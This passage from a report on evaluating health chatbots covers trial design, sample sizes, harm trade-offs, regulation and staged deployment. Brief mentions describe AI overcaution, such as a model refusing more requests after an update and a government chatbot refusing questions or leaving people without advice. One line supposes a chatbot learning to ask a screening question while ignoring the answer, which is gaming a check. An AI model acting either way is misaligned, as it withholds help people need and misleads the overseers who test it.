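Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally. In the German trial, people's overall accuracy hardly changed with ChatGPT, but the share of emergencies they recognised rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, and the share of self-care cases they got right fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. The improvement in emergencies wasn't statistically significant, probably because the trial included few of them. If it is real, ChatGPT made people safer but also sent more of them to a doctor unnecessarily.

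Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that each arm contains 100 people, 10 of them with emergencies. With usual resources, 4 people miss an emergency and 20 seek more care than they need. With the chatbot, 1 misses an emergency and 35 seek too much care. The chatbot arm makes 36 mistakes against 24, so it is less accurate. If one missed emergency does as much harm as *w* unnecessary visits, the two arms do equal harm when

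4*w* + 20 = *w* + 35, so *w* = 5

Anyone who thinks a missed emergency is worse than five unnecessary visits should prefer the chatbot. Before it sees the results, the health service should decide with doctors and patients how many unnecessary visits count as much as one missed emergency. It should also report both error rates so that others can apply their own weights. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, decision curve analysis, which shows how the net benefit changes with the trade-off between the two errors.

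### Find out where the answer was lost

The totals show whether the chatbot helped, and the transcripts can show why. Take a vignette about the student with the two-week headache. Someone reading a transcript can check in order:

1. Did the participant mention that the housemates have headaches too, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked?
2. Did the chatbot then raise carbon monoxide and advise leaving the house?
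3. Was that advice prominent, or was it fourth on a list?
4. Did the participant choose urgent care?

When coders answer a sequence of yes-or-no questions about each transcript, the first "no" shows where the conversation went wrong and what kind of fix it needs. In a carbon monoxide case, for example, if the participant never mentioned their housemates, the chatbot needs to ask more questions. If the chatbot listed carbon monoxide fourth, it needs to rank causes by danger. Participants who reach the right answer even though the chatbot never gave it need a separate code. Two people should code each transcript independently and report how often they agree.

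*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that such description should be the main goal. After a trial run with volunteers, it concludes that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. That is a good reason to read a few dozen transcripts before a large trial, when the chatbot is still easy to change. But the health service does have to decide whether to launch, and a detailed description of 20 conversations can't show whether people choose better care overall.

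### How many people?

In the Oxford trial, about 43% of the control group chose the right level of care. Suppose the health service wants to detect a rise from 43% to 53%. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which is called 80% power. The number of independent responses needed in each arm is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.53 × 0.47) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 388

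or about 390. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and the 0.10 is the difference to detect. Because that difference is squared, halving it to five points would roughly quadruple the number, to about 1,550.

If each person answers two cases, the answers aren't fully independent, because someone who gets one right is more likely to get the other right. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number of responses has to grow by a factor of

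1 + (2 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.2

This gives about 465 responses per arm from about 233 people, so asking each person for two answers still saves a lot of recruiting. For more complicated designs, researchers can simulate data containing the effect they expect and count how often their analysis detects it. Kopka and colleagues did this for an expected rise from 59% to 67% and arrived at a target of 540 participants.

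*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends accepting only a 0.5% risk of a false positive for new claims, instead of 5%, because early studies in a young field set precedents. That would raise the required sample size from 388 to about 658. It allows less strict thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. For a local decision that the service can reverse, 5% seems defensible, as long as the service reports the full range of plausible effects.

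Comparing subgroups takes many more people. Suppose the trial is also meant to test whether poor readers gain less than good readers, and half the participants are in each subgroup. Each subgroup's uplift is estimated from half the data, which doubles its variance (a measure of uncertainty), and subtracting one uplift from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a ten-point difference in uplift therefore takes about four times as many responses as detecting a ten-point uplift overall, or roughly 1,550 per arm. Researchers who can't collect that many should say so in their report, because finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that the subgroups benefit equally.

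### How many cases?

Adding participants to a trial can't make up for testing too few medical cases. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, points out that few researchers would trust a comparison of five highly varied people with five others, yet many make essentially the same mistake when choosing what to show participants. Medical cases also vary, so a chatbot might help a lot with a blood clot but do harm with hay fever.

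Suppose that the chatbot's true uplift varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the researchers pick ten cases at random. Even if they knew the uplift on each of the ten exactly, their average would differ from the average over all cases by a typical error of

15 ÷ √10 ≈ 4.7 points

The 95% range would extend at least 9 points either way, so an average uplift of 8 points on these cases would be compatible with no uplift in general. Even a million participants wouldn't narrow that range, but using forty cases would halve it, because the typical error would fall to 2.4 points. A trial with ten vignettes, like the Oxford trial, can therefore estimate the effect precisely for those ten conditions but much less precisely for symptoms as a whole.

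Each person can answer two of the forty cases, chosen at random. With 465 responses per arm, that provides about 12 per case, which is too few to judge any single case but enough to estimate the average. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people who each respond to 40 words. That number doesn't apply to medical decisions, but a trial of them also needs to plan for the number of both people and cases.

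### Fix the plan and watch for changes

Before the trial starts, the service should preregister it by publishing a dated plan that names the main outcome, the harm weights, the subgroups, the sample size and the rules for excluding people. Otherwise, researchers who find no effect on decisions could try other outcomes, such as confidence, speed or satisfaction, until one looks good. They can still explore the data afterwards if they label the results as exploratory.

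Dropout can make randomised groups no longer comparable. Suppose 94% of the control arm finish and half of them are right, while only 70% of the chatbot arm finish and 60% of them are right. Among those who finish, the chatbot seems to be ten points better. But accuracy across the whole chatbot arm would be 42% if everyone who dropped out would have been wrong, and 72% if they would all have been right. The same calculation gives 47% to 53% for the control arm, so the chatbot's real effect could be anywhere from −11 to +25 points.

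These extremes are unlikely, but they show how little the ten-point difference proves. Researchers could narrow the range by asking participants who want to leave the trial to give a final answer first. They could also narrow it by doing the attention checks before randomisation, as Kopka and colleagues did, since exclusions at that stage can't make the arms differ.

The chatbot can also change during the trial. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests after an update partway through the team's work, and that the team could no longer use the earlier version. Ideally, the developer agrees to keep one version fixed for the whole trial. If that isn't possible, researchers can send the same test messages every day and record when the replies change. They should also keep recruiting to all arms at the same pace, so that an update doesn't coincide with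 a change in who takes part. Without a fixed version, the result describes the product over those weeks rather than one version of it.

### From written cases to ordinary use

A trial with vignettes comes first because mistakes in it hurt nobody. If the chatbot doesn't help people in that trial, the service has little reason to try it on patients. McKinney and colleagues describe a further step, silent deployment, in which a system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. This can reveal cases that the vignettes missed, but it tests only the model, because no patient reads the replies.

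A supervised pilot then lets real patients use the system while staff stand ready to correct it. In Google's study of AMIE, a doctor watched every conversation. Hasani and colleagues planned less intensive supervision for two trials at a Dresden hospital, in which AI rewrites medical letters in plain language. Each trial has 150 patients per arm, and staff check each text against the original before the patient sees it. The plan defines in advance what counts as harm, including a clinically relevant error or distress that requires unplanned support. An independent overseer reviews these events every quarter, and staff must report serious ones within 72 hours.

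Those safeguards would suit the health service's pilot, but the Dresden trials' outcome measures would not. Patients rate the conversation with their doctor and their own understanding, and neither rating shows whether they understood correctly. The trials also exclude people who can't read or don't speak German. Hasani and colleagues disclose that one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that developed the system.

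A field trial finally offers the chatbot under ordinary conditions, without anyone watching each conversation. Many people will ignore it. When a Chinese hospital offered patients a chatbot before their appointments, only 17% used it. If a chatbot improves decisions by 10 points among the 17% who use it, the average over everyone offered it is only 1.7 points. To detect that, the trial needs about

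(10 ÷ 1.7)² ≈ 35 times

as many people, or more than 13,000 per arm. Restricting the comparison to people who chose to use the chatbot would avoid this, but it would throw away the benefit of randomisation.

Offering the chatbot at some clinics and not others is simpler to organise, but the trial then needs more patients because those at the same clinic resemble each other. With 200 patients per clinic and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the earlier formula gives 1 + 199 × 0.01 ≈ 3, so the trial needs three times as many patients.

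Choosing an outcome also becomes harder at this stage. McKinney and colleagues note that the most important outcomes, such as deaths, have many causes besides the AI, while those that are easy to attribute to it matter less. For the health service, a reasonable compromise would be to have clinicians judge from the records whether each person sought the right level of care in time, without knowing which arm of the trial the person was in. They would also need to follow up people who stayed at home, since some of them may have had emergencies that were missed.

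### Are trials too slow and too expensive?

IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* describes growing concern in the social sector that randomised trials can't keep up with AI, with some people calling for quicker methods instead. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues raised the cost of repeating trials. One said of reviewers' requests for results on another model, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run."

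IDinsight replies that this is no reason to abandon trials, and the timing of past trials supports that view. Kopka and colleagues recruited their participants in three days and paid them at most about €350 in total. The Oxford trial collected its data in eight weeks and paid its participants about £2,900. Its paper appeared sixteen months later, so most of the delay came after data collection. These amounts leave out recruitment fees and staff time, and both trials used online panels and written cases. Recruiting people with low literacy costs more, and field trials cost far more. But a health service that needs an answer about written cases can get one within a few months if it doesn't wait for a journal.

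Later trials are cheaper because the service can reuse the cases, the website, the scoring rules and the analysis code. It should keep some cases unpublished, since published ones may end up in the training data of future models. It can't reuse the old control group, because search engines change and people get better at using AI. Each trial of a new model therefore needs a new control group, recruited at the same time, whose members use their usual resources. If the old model is still available, a small group using it can show whether a better result comes from the new model or from more experienced users.

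Companies and public services can also get evidence from launches they were planning anyway. One practitioner pointed out to Paskov and colleagues that new products often reach users in phases because not everyone can have them at once. If the organization picks the first users at random, the people still waiting form a control group at little extra cost.

Not every small update needs a trial. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once experiments with people have linked a model's behaviour to an effect on users, researchers can test for that behaviour automatically. Suppose the health service finds that people choose better care when the chatbot asks whether anyone else at home is ill. It could then check in an afternoon whether each updated version still asks that question. But a chatbot could learn to ask the question and still ignore the answer, so the service would have to retest the link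 with people from time to time.

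## What evidence should a decision to deploy rest on?

Once its trial is over, the health service has to decide whether to put the chatbot on its website. It should base that decision on how people's outcomes with the chatbot compare with the outcomes they would have had without it. The model's accuracy when tested alone is not enough, because two chatbots with the same score can have opposite effects on their users. Even if the trial shows an improvement, a launch may not be justified, because the chatbot can also cause a new harm.

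### Three more emergencies and 57 needless visits

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people with symptoms visit the website and 50 of them have emergencies. With their usual resources, 60% of those 50 seek care promptly, and 20% of the other 950 make an urgent visit they don't need. The chatbot raises both shares by six percentage points.

| Of 1,000 people | Usual resources | Chatbot | Change |
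|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that promptly reach care | 30 of 50 | 33 of 50 | +3 |
| Unnecessary urgent visits | 190 of 950 | 247 of 950 | +57 |

The chatbot adds 57 needless visits and prevents 3 missed emergencies, so it does more good than harm only if one missed emergency is worse than 19 needless visits. A stroke patient who waits too long can be disabled for life, and preventing that may justify 19 needless visits. But if the emergency department is already full, the 57 extra visitors also delay care for people who need it, and the service should count that harm too.

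Both shares rise by the same amount here, so the threshold of 19 is the number of people without an emergency for each person with one. If 10 in 1,000 visitors had emergencies, the threshold would be 990 ÷ 10 = 99. On a page for people with chest pain, where 200 in 1,000 might have emergencies, it would be 800 ÷ 200 = 4. The service could reasonably launch the chatbot on the chest pain page but not on the home page, even though its benchmark score would be the same in both places.

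### What developers publish

Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on 11 January 2026, four days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. Both let people connect their medical records. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes the launches as a move from benchmark results to consumer products.

OpenAI's best-known published evidence on health is HealthBench, which doesn't measure what people do after reading a reply. A Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health appeared on 23 February, nearly seven weeks after the launch, but it didn't measure people's decisions either. Healthcare Brew reports that the Mount Sinai team called it the first independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

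OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, calls the product's name misleading for this reason and argues that health chatbots are legally medical devices.

The statement probably affects the product's legal position more than it affects what people ask. The Pew survey found that a quarter of American adults already use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms. Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew that people will realistically use ChatGPT Health for this too, whatever OpenAI intends.

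### What regulators require

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates health software depends largely on what the company claims the software does. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* quotes Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, as saying in January 2026 that software "simply providing information" needs no FDA regulation unless the company claims that something is medical grade. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA* reports that he took the same view of ChatGPT and Google, saying "we're not going to outrun that lion", even if some of their answers are wrong.

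That week, the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency reduced the range of products it oversees and did so without public input. Makary presented the changes as AI policy, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither document specifically mentions AI.

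The FDA also keeps a list of software it doesn't intend to regulate, including checklists of common symptoms that suggest possible conditions and advise users when to consult a professional. Participants in the Oxford trial had much the same two tasks, and chatbots made them worse at identifying possible conditions and no better at deciding when to seek care. But the FDA's entry describes a fixed checklist, which is much easier to examine in full than an open conversation.

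MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit. It also quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions an apparent exception, UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to converse with patients, but its decisions follow a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises, which may be why the agency doesn't count it as a generative AI device.

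In the EU and the UK, whether software is regulated as a medical device also depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software intended for medical purposes such as diagnosis or treatment, and it requires the manufacturer to carry out a clinical evaluation, which can draw on existing studies. A company that sells a symptom checker for diagnosis may therefore need clinical evidence when the developer of a general chatbot does not, even if people ask both products about the same symptoms.

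American policy may change. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the agency says is neither guidance nor a change of policy. It received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, and that the FDA hasn't said which chatbot functions count as devices.

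The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain would rank as high-risk, even though the software only provides information. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for clinicians, because patients are less able to judge an answer. It also recognises that advising either too much or too little care can be a safety problem.

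A reminder to see a doctor may not lower a chatbot's risk rating. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes a chatbot's advice any less directive. Innolitics interprets the FDA's paper to mean that the agency has already decided it doesn't.

Developers would test a device in two stages, starting with benchmarks. These could check whether the device asks follow-up questions and how well it serves people with different dialects or levels of literacy. The FDA would want these tests run on the finished product, "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). That would avoid testing a model through software that behaves differently from the public app.

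Benchmarks may miss problems in how people use a device, as Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains, so the agency would add a stage called clinical confirmation. It lists five methods:

- testing the device on past messages or data from real patients
- running it silently alongside real care
- having actors play patients
- having clinicians review real cases
- running a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

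Only a prospective study with a comparison group could measure uplift. When a chatbot is tested on past messages, the patients who wrote them can't answer its questions, and when it runs silently, nobody acts on its advice. Actors can answer questions, but they have learned the case beforehand and don't have to decide whether to go to hospital. Clinicians who review the advice don't find out whether a patient understood it. The agency says it might not need a prospective study in every case, so a chatbot could pass both stages without anyone measuring whether it helps people choose better care.

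### Two government chatbots

The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about federal services, on 29 September 2026. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that it uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok to answer from about 29,000 government websites. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a press release in which the White House promises "an up-to-date answer" to any question. Neither article mentions a trial with members of the public before the launch, though there may have been one.

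The chatbot's answers to political questions changed on the day it launched. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official sources show no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. While President Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began to refuse political questions. A test from the day before would no longer have described how it handled them. Any chatbot's operator can change it this quickly, so evidence from before a launch has to come with a record of what has changed since.

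According to the website, its answers get better the more specific people are, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances", but that advice helps only people who know which circumstances matter.

Within a day of America.gov's launch, the physician Céline Gounder asked its chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. She reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some right and some wrong. A quick check like this can expose a bad answer, but it can't show what a parent would decide after reading it.

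Sam, an earlier American government chatbot, started on a much smaller scale. *Breaking into Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how staff drew a flowchart of all Sam's responses and put the chatbot on just three pages of USA.gov, the government's information website. In a little over a month it had more than 4,000 users, 78% of whom successfully asked their question and got an answer. Staff could read every possible reply in advance, which isn't feasible with a language model, and a mistake would have reached few people. But the 78% doesn't show how many people solved their problem, or how many would have solved it with an ordinary web page.

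America.gov gives only answers and links for now, but the government plans to let people complete applications and renewals there by early 2027. A misunderstanding could then lead to a rejected application instead of a poor answer, so good results from the current site wouldn't justify launching the new service. The new service should be easier to evaluate, because agencies know which applications they approve. They could offer the chatbot to a random half of applicants and compare how many in each group get what they are entitled to.

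### Test first, or release and monitor?

Bean and colleagues want developers to test chatbots with diverse, real users before release, much as drug companies run clinical trials. Their results support this. Participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models, even though they had done worse, so a developer who relied on complaints after release might never have discovered the problem.

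The best argument against waiting for a trial is that many people already ask general chatbots about their health, and delaying a specialised one leaves them with whatever they use now. In STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, a group of clinical safety researchers see reasons for cautious enthusiasm, because patients who struggle to get care could soon have better advice at little or no cost. They also warn that medicine is unprepared for chatbots that operate autonomously.

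How strong this reply is depends on whom the new chatbot attracts. Suppose that 55% of people with emergencies go promptly for care after asking a general chatbot, 60% after using a search engine, and 58% after using a new health chatbot. The new chatbot helps people who switch from the general one by 3 points and harms people who switch from search by 2. If *a* is the share of its users who would otherwise have asked the general chatbot, it does more good than harm when

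3*a* > 2(1 − *a*), so *a* > 40%

A trial whose control group can use anything they like, including general chatbots, compares the AI system being tested with what people would otherwise use. The comparison then doesn't depend on assuming that everyone would have used a worse chatbot, as advocates of early release might, or a search engine, as critics might.

Delay also has a price. Imagine that 10,000 people with symptoms visit the health service's website each month and 500 of them have emergencies. If the chatbot gets 6% more of the 500 to care, a six-month delay costs

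500 × 0.06 × 6 = 180

emergencies that would have reached care in time. If it has the opposite effect, launching immediately does the same damage in six months, and the damage continues until somebody notices. The case for releasing first is therefore only as good as the monitoring that follows.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release covers one version of a device in one group of people, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The firm's clients would save money, but the firm is right that a study before release can't cover later versions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules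 that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools.

The agency has offered this exchange in guidance on other devices, but Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to accept it in practice. It is already trying something similar in a pilot programme called TEMPO, which exempts companies from authorisation before release while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

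Monitoring can replace a trial only if it measures what the trial would have measured. The agency suggests repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance. These methods mainly examine what the device writes. A clinician could approve a reply that names the right condition without knowing that the user passed over it, as many people did in the Oxford trial. The methods also lack a comparison group without the chatbot, so they can't show what difference it makes.

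A phased launch would fill that gap. To detect a rise from 60% to 66% with 80% power, the service needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.66 × 0.34) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,011

emergencies in each group. If the website offers the chatbot to a random half of its visitors, each group has 250 emergencies a month and the answer arrives in about four months. If the service launches for nearly everyone and holds back only 5% of visitors, the small group has 25 emergencies a month, and the same comparison takes nearly two years. Both estimates assume that everyone who is offered the chatbot uses it and that the service can find out what happened to every visitor, so a real launch would take longer.

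Someone must also be responsible for gathering this evidence. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. But measuring outcomes would require both the developer's record of the conversation and the hospital's record of the visit, and usually neither party has both. Combining them would require the patient's consent. The FDA currently requires no such monitoring for general chatbots, which fall outside its device rules.

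### Limits on what a chatbot may do

Kenny Lin, a family physician, writes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots can help in low-stakes situations, such as translating medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. He doesn't think they are ready to decide how urgently someone needs care, and says they must first get much better at asking for facts that patients don't realise are relevant.

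This approach lets people have the benefits that seem safest while researchers test the rest. But it is hard to know which tasks are low-stakes. Lin's list also includes brainstorming possible causes of symptoms, which chatbots made people worse at in the Oxford trial. Brainstorming may be harmless when someone has already booked an appointment, but it is riskier when they use the list of causes to decide whether to book one.

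A limit is also hard to enforce in conversation. Scribner reports that when Axios asked America.gov one of the site's own suggested questions, about how to invest in a child's future, the chatbot said it couldn't give investment, tax or legal advice, then listed methods that families typically use. A health chatbot could likewise decline to diagnose a headache and then list its likely causes. Stricter refusals would prevent this but could leave someone in an emergency without advice. Excessive refusal would therefore also count as a failure under the FDA's proposed benchmarks.

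The alternative is to limit who uses a chatbot without supervision. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that experts at an FDA meeting on AI for mental health wanted the agency to distinguish products sold directly to consumers from those that patients use under clinical oversight. Supervising clinicians can catch dangerous mistakes, and the doctors who watched Google's AMIE were ready to do this. But supervision takes staff time that a chatbot might have saved, and people without a doctor can't get it.

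Supervision could be temporary. The health service could begin with nurses reading every conversation, then only a sample once they rarely have to step in. But patients who know a nurse is reading may be more willing to follow the advice, or less careful about checking it, so the service would have to measure people's decisions again after it removed the nurses.

### What each kind of evidence can justify

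The positions are easier to reconcile if a decision to deploy is a series of smaller decisions, each with its own standard of evidence.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Answers to complete questions | Rejecting a weak model or choosing which to test further |
| Graded replies and written cases | Advice in situations the testers chose | Fixing a fault, or stopping a launch because of a dangerous one |
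| Simulated users | Conversations with a model that plays the person | Choosing between designs, after comparison with real users |
| User trial with vignettes | People's choices compared with usual resources | A supervised pilot with patients |
| Supervised pilot | Real conversations, with staff ready to step in | A field trial without constant supervision |
| Field trial | Change in real outcomes | A launch for similar people and tasks |
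| Monitoring after release | Changes in the product, its users and their outcomes | Continuing, correcting or withdrawing it |

Stopping a launch takes less evidence than approving one. If a chatbot repeatedly tells an asthma patient to wait a day or two, that fault is worth fixing even if nobody knows how often real patients would follow the advice. But a chatbot that handles the same case perfectly may still fail with a patient who doesn't mention how often he has used his inhaler.

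The standard should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how quickly someone could correct it. A city library that wants a chatbot to explain its opening hours can launch it after staff have tried it for an afternoon. A tool that drafts complaint letters might need only a vignette trial, since people can read a letter before they send it. For advice on whether to call an ambulance, the health service should go through every stage in the table.

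An average can conceal harm to the people whom the service most needs to help. Suppose the chatbot gets 10 points more of the emergencies to care among the 80% of patients who read well, and 10 points fewer among the 20% who don't. The average effect is

0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 10 = +6 points

which is the six-point improvement from the example at the start. In the Kenyan trial, an average close to zero similarly concealed losses among the weaker businesses. The service could still launch the chatbot for good readers, but only if it has another way to help the others, such as a phone line that is just as easy to find. Testing the model with messages in different dialects or with simple vocabulary can't replace this comparison, because it doesn't show whether people understood the reply.

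The health service should decide in advance which results would lead it to change or withdraw the chatbot. Malek, in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, lists triggers for reassessment among the topics on which the FDA sought comments. The service could rerun the written cases on the same day that it introduces a new model or a new set of instructions. If the chatbot then asks fewer questions or recommends a different level of care, the service could return to the old version while it runs another user trial. A rise in missed emergencies among poor readers should be enough to withdraw the chatbot for them, even if the overall average is improving.
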